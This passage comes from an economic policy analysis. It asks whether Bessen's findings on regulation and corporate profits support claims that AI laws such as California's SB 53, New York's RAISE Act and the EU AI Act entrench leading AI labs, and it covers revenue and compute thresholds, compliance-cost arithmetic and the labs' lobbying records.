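Cheaper borrowing and lower taxes account for some of the growth in profits that people attribute to market power. Michael Smolyansky, an economist at the Federal Reserve, calculated in *End of an Era* (2023) that falling interest and tax rates produced more than 40% of the growth in large US companies' real profits between 1989 and 2019. This does not affect Bessen's result for operating margins, because operating profit is what a company earns before interest and tax. It is more of a problem for his valuation results, because when interest rates fall, investors will pay more for the same profits, and Tobin's Q rises without any change in competition.

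Intangibles are a more direct rival explanation for high profits. In *Rents and Intangible Capital* (2023), Nicolas Crouzet and Janice Eberly divide the gap between companies' market value and their investment into the value of intangibles, the rents on physical capital, and the rents on intangibles. The two parts involving intangibles account for much of the gap. Bessen's analysis allows for intangibles only through rough proxies, and a company's software or way of organising work may be worth far more than those proxies suggest.

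If intangibles were making the leading firms more efficient, productivity should have risen along with concentration. Philippon reports that this happened in the 1990s in *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research. In the 2000s the relationship turned negative, which points towards rent seeking. Singla finds something similar for concentration driven by regulation. Philippon cautions that "a fair assessment is that we do not know for sure," because data on individual firms' prices are lacking.

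### What Bessen concluded later

Bessen later returned to technology, the explanation he had favoured before 2016. In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020), he found that industries that invest more in their own software systems are more concentrated, and that their four largest firms pull ahead of the rest in size, productivity and operating margins. He concluded that these systems played a major part in the rise of both concentration and profit margins, and a larger part than any general decline in competition.

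The later study does not refute the 2016 work, which looked at the average listed firm and found that concentration explained little of the rise in profits. The later study is mostly about the gap between an industry's leaders and its other firms. The two explanations might also overlap, since an industry that builds complicated systems may attract complicated rules, and a regression that includes only one factor could attribute the other's effect to it.

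Still, regulation is no longer central to Bessen's argument. In *The New Goliaths* (2022), he argues that large firms dominate because they own software that rivals can't buy or easily copy, and his main remedy is to help that technology spread. When he discusses regulation, he mostly looks at how software has affected it, by making products so complex that regulators struggle to see what firms are doing, as when Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass emissions tests.

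## How the finding bears on claims that AI rules protect leading labs

Few arguments about AI rules seem to cite Bessen's paper directly. Writers who cite it by name have mostly been discussing regulation in general. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quoted the *Harvard Business Review* article, and Coyote Blog's *The Corporate State, In One Chart* (2016) went further than Bessen, claiming that behind any regulation there is a large corporation "able to use it to throttle competition".

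People who say that AI rules entrench incumbents usually don't rely on Bessen, so the weaknesses in his paper don't refute them. In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), Joshua Levine argues that complex AI rules favour large companies with legal teams over start-ups. His notes cite a study of entry regulation and incumbents' profits and another on how the GDPR affected new apps, but not Bessen, although the Cato Institute published both Levine's paper and Bessen's brief. The Washington Examiner's *Four reasons why the OpenAI CEO would lobby for more regulation* credits "a recent study" with showing that costly rules raise large firms' profits and lower small firms'. That sounds like Singla's result, since Bessen didn't compare large firms with small ones.

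### Bootleggers, Baptists and AI labs

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license powerful AI systems. Scott Lincicome, an economic policy writer at the Cato Institute, responded the following week in The Dispatch with *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation*. He argued that an industry leader's request is a poor reason to regulate, because incumbents have a long history of asking for rules that hurt their competitors. In the version on Cato's website, he cited studies by Singla, by Bailey and Thomas, and by Calcagno and Sobel, whose 2014 study found that regulation "appears to operate as a fixed cost".

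AI rules can protect leading labs without anyone being dishonest. The economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" takes its name from bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they gained a day without legal competition. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applies the theory to OpenAI's Sam Altman. He allows that Altman's appeal for regulation may be altruistic, but points out that OpenAI would help set the standards everyone else had to meet. He also worries that "sandboxes", in which companies test products together with regulators, would let each company learn what its competitors were developing.

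The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applied the theory to AI in 2026, casting AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. Legislators depend on the developers for technical knowledge, so the developers can influence how a law defines the companies it covers, while people who have not yet founded a company have no lobbyists. R Street also suggests that competition gives the developers a motive. Five or six companies have traded the lead in AI, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80% since 2023. Companies under that much pressure have good reason to want protection, although the same figures show that whatever rules existed had not yet given them much of it.

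In August 2026, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily meet. He said such rules would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. He compared a new AI regulator to the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports the dispute in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a "DMV for AI"*.

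### From Bessen's companies to AI developers

Bessen's finding supports this argument only if four claims are true: complex regulation raises listed companies' profits, it does so by keeping competitors out, complying with AI rules is a fixed cost that burdens small developers more, and the proposed AI rules impose that kind of cost.

Bessen's data give some support to the claim about profits, though much of that support comes from banking and a few other industries. But Calomiris and colleagues, whom Lincicome himself cites, found in 2020 that regulation generally harms firms' financial performance, though it harms larger firms less. Similarly, The Dispatch's *Regulations can create the monopolies they're meant to prevent* reports that the GDPR cut the profits of small IT firms by 12% and of large ones by 4.6%. In both cases, large firms gain an advantage over small ones even though their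 own financial performance suffers.

Bessen's estimate also implies only a small effect for a single AI rule. In his main estimate, each additional million words of relevant federal regulation is associated with an operating margin 1.2 percentage points higher. At that rate, a 20,000-word federal AI rule would be associated with an increase of 0.024 points, or $240,000 a year for a developer with $1 billion in revenue. Bessen didn't design the estimate for single rules, and his index excludes state and European law. But the calculation shows that his result is about large bodies of rules that built up over decades, and AI developers have faced very little regulation of that kind. Kahn repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though Kahn adds that California's newer law makes this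 less true at the state level.

The claim about entry is weaker still, because Bessen has no data on new firms and later studies reach different conclusions. In AI, the cost of computing already keeps most newcomers from building frontier models. An economist interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that the idea of regulatory entry barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". If a challenger needs $1 billion to train a model, a $2 million compliance bill adds 0.2% to that.

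In early 2024, another interviewee thought that AI companies weren't yet trying to use rules as a barrier because they had not commercialised their products. By August 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so the companies now have a great deal to protect.

Compliance costs can be a poor guide to how a rule affects competition. Some challengers compete by releasing models that anyone can download and modify. A rule requiring developers to keep control of a model after release could end that kind of competition while costing a closed lab almost nothing. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), warn that developers might lobby for limits on computing power or for safety standards that make entry harder.

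### What a $2 million rule costs

The Dispatch's article on monopolies gives an example of the fixed-cost argument. A compliance bill of $2 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but 20% for a start-up with $10 million, which is more than most start-ups could bear.

An exemption changes the result. If the rule applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing while the large company still pays $2 million. The burden then falls most heavily on a challenger that has just outgrown the exemption. With $501 million in revenue, it pays about 0.4% of its revenue, more than a hundred times the share paid by a company the size of Anthropic (about 0.003%).

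Even so, a cost of 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to stop the challenger. With an operating margin of 15%, it could recover that cost from about $13 million of extra sales. The cost would have to reach $25 million a year to take 5% of the challenger's revenue. If the exemption ended at $10 million instead, a start-up that crossed the line would immediately face the full cost, equal to 20% of its revenue, and might well choose to stay small or sell itself to a larger company. Trebbi and colleagues found that mid-sized firms have the highest compliance costs, which fits this pattern.

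Delay could matter more than fees. Suppose a developer needs government approval before it can release a model, and approval takes three months. An established lab can keep selling its older models while it waits. A challenger that has no other product and spends $20 million a month on staff and computing would lose $60 million, which is 30 times the compliance bill. Sacks's complaint about queues is therefore more serious than the general one about paperwork, but it applies only to rules that require approval.

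### Where the thresholds are

The best-known American laws on advanced AI mostly don't protect leading labs, because they require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but exempt small ones. The table compares them with the EU's AI Act and a bill in Congress. Several of these measures decide which developers to cover based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

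| Law or bill | What triggers the main duties | Exemption for low revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Over $100 million spent on training | No, but the spending threshold excludes most start-ups |
| California SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes, from the main duties |
| New York RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | At least $100 million spent on training in the legislature's version; over $500 million in revenue after amendment | Yes, after amendment |
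| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations for the "systemic risk" duties | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate bill, 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations | No |

SB 53's sponsors added the revenue condition during drafting. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier threshold of $100 million, meant to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has only some of the law's duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have met both conditions in 2025. A training run at the compute threshold would have cost them an estimated high tens of millions of dollars.

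In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib answers the objection that SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would burden small firms. He argues that very few start-ups can spend $100 million on training, and that those that can are probably able to write a safety plan and follow it. This is convincing for direct costs, but a company with large investors and no sales could have met that spending threshold. One advantage of a revenue threshold is that it would exempt such a company.

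Exempt companies might also face indirect costs. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, argues that SB 1047 would have affected young companies because they build their products on the large models it covered. Engine expected SB 53 to add cost and uncertainty too, but much less. These costs could hurt start-ups that make AI applications, though they wouldn't protect a leading lab from competition by other developers of large models.

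The argument that AI rules protect incumbents fits the EU's law better. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so if cost rises in line with compute, a developer could reach it for less than $10 million at 2025 prices. That cost will keep falling as chips improve, and the law has no revenue condition to exempt small companies. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models also have some duties, although open-source developers are exempt from some of them.

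The Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let developers deploy an advanced system only if they took part in a federal evaluation programme. That is fairly close to licensing, and any delay could hurt a new competitor. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls licensing anti-competitive but supports binding standards and a dedicated regulator.

Laws on how businesses use AI can affect companies far smaller than the leading labs. Levine reports that dozens of small Colorado businesses and start-ups objected to that state's 2024 AI law. In California, AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, defined its terms so broadly that the state's water board thought it might cover Excel workbooks. The American Enterprise Institute (2025) published an estimate that the bill could cost individual firms $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The estimate came from asking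 four AI models, so it is only a rough guess, but the low end, $200,000 a year, would be 2% of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales. The fixed-cost argument is much stronger for a law like this than for SB 53, though most of the companies paying would use AI rather than compete with the leading labs.

### Which companies fought the rules

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

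The following year, Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reported that AI companies also opposed SB 53, though it was more modest. OpenAI warned that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to an environmental law that critics blame for California's housing shortage. But Anthropic endorsed the bill that September.

An incumbent that fights a rule doesn't seem to expect rents from it, so this record counts against the idea that the leading labs as a group wanted these laws for protection. They could still have benefited from the laws, as Bessen says cable companies did after the 1992 Cable Act. Companies may also oppose one rule while asking for another. Altman called for licensing in 2023, but OpenAI also lobbied the EU to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" category, according to *Reverse Regulatory Capture*.

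Anthropic's support for SB 53 is harder to interpret. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, because this costs them little and forces competitors to match them. That motive could apply to Anthropic, which already had a published safety policy. But the competitors that SB 53 would burden are other very large developers, so the law might give Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI or xAI without keeping any new company out.

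Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks that whether regulation helps incumbents "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". According to Kahn, he said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the most advanced developers and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. SB 53 fits that description. Amodei also accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it requires, a tendency that small-firm exemptions do not reverse.

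### Capture through weak rules

Sacks and Lincicome worry about rules that are too strict, but most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak regulation or none. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as any policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence, so it includes companies getting rules weakened or blocked. In their 17 interviews, held in early 2024 with people in government, universities and think tanks, only three interviewees discussed companies using rules against competitors.

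Opinions from a small sample can't show which kind of capture is more common, and none of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Their examples are more useful. One interviewee described industry efforts to move obligations from the developers of AI models to the businesses that use them. Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to do this. Such a change weakens the rules for the largest companies and increases the burden on smaller ones, so the two kinds of capture can occur together.

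Another example is Mistral, a French AI start-up, which lobbied for an exemption from parts of the EU's AI Act with the help of Cédric O, a former senior French official. This lobbying gives some support to the view that strict rules threaten challengers. It also shows that smaller companies can seek special treatment.

There are commercial interests on every side of the debate. Kahn reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and the company could gain a lot from rules that slowed its rivals. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which makes its money by investing in smaller technology companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state AI laws fall hardest on such companies, which it calls "Little Tech". Leading the Future, a campaign that supports AI-friendly candidates, had assembled $100 million for the 2026 elections, according to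 TechCentral.ie. Morgan Chalfant (2026), in Semafor's *Debatable*, reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were also spending money on politics. Because of such interests, Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, though a self-interested accusation can still be correct.

Some supporters of regulation take the risk of capture as seriously as its opponents do. In comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had thought capture was the most likely outcome, and that this had made him question whether his policy work was helping. (Maxwell Tabarrok is not the Tabarrok who co-wrote the study of start-up rates.) But Kokotajlo believes that leaving advanced AI unregulated would be even more dangerous, so he favours rules that he thinks would be harder to corrupt. At a minimum, he wants developers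 to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe.

Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of such rules had written very little about how capture might make AI more dangerous. He also distrusts arguments that a risky policy is worth trying because the alternative is worse. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. That comparison supports regulation only if regulation is more likely to help than to harm, which Ngo doubts.

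Kokotajlo also argued that companies would find it harder to capture a pause in AI development than a more complicated set of rules. That agrees with Bessen's suspicion of complexity, and a short rule leaves less room for special exemptions. But a pause could still protect incumbents. If it stopped everyone from training more powerful models, the leading companies could keep selling the best ones while challengers were unable to catch up.
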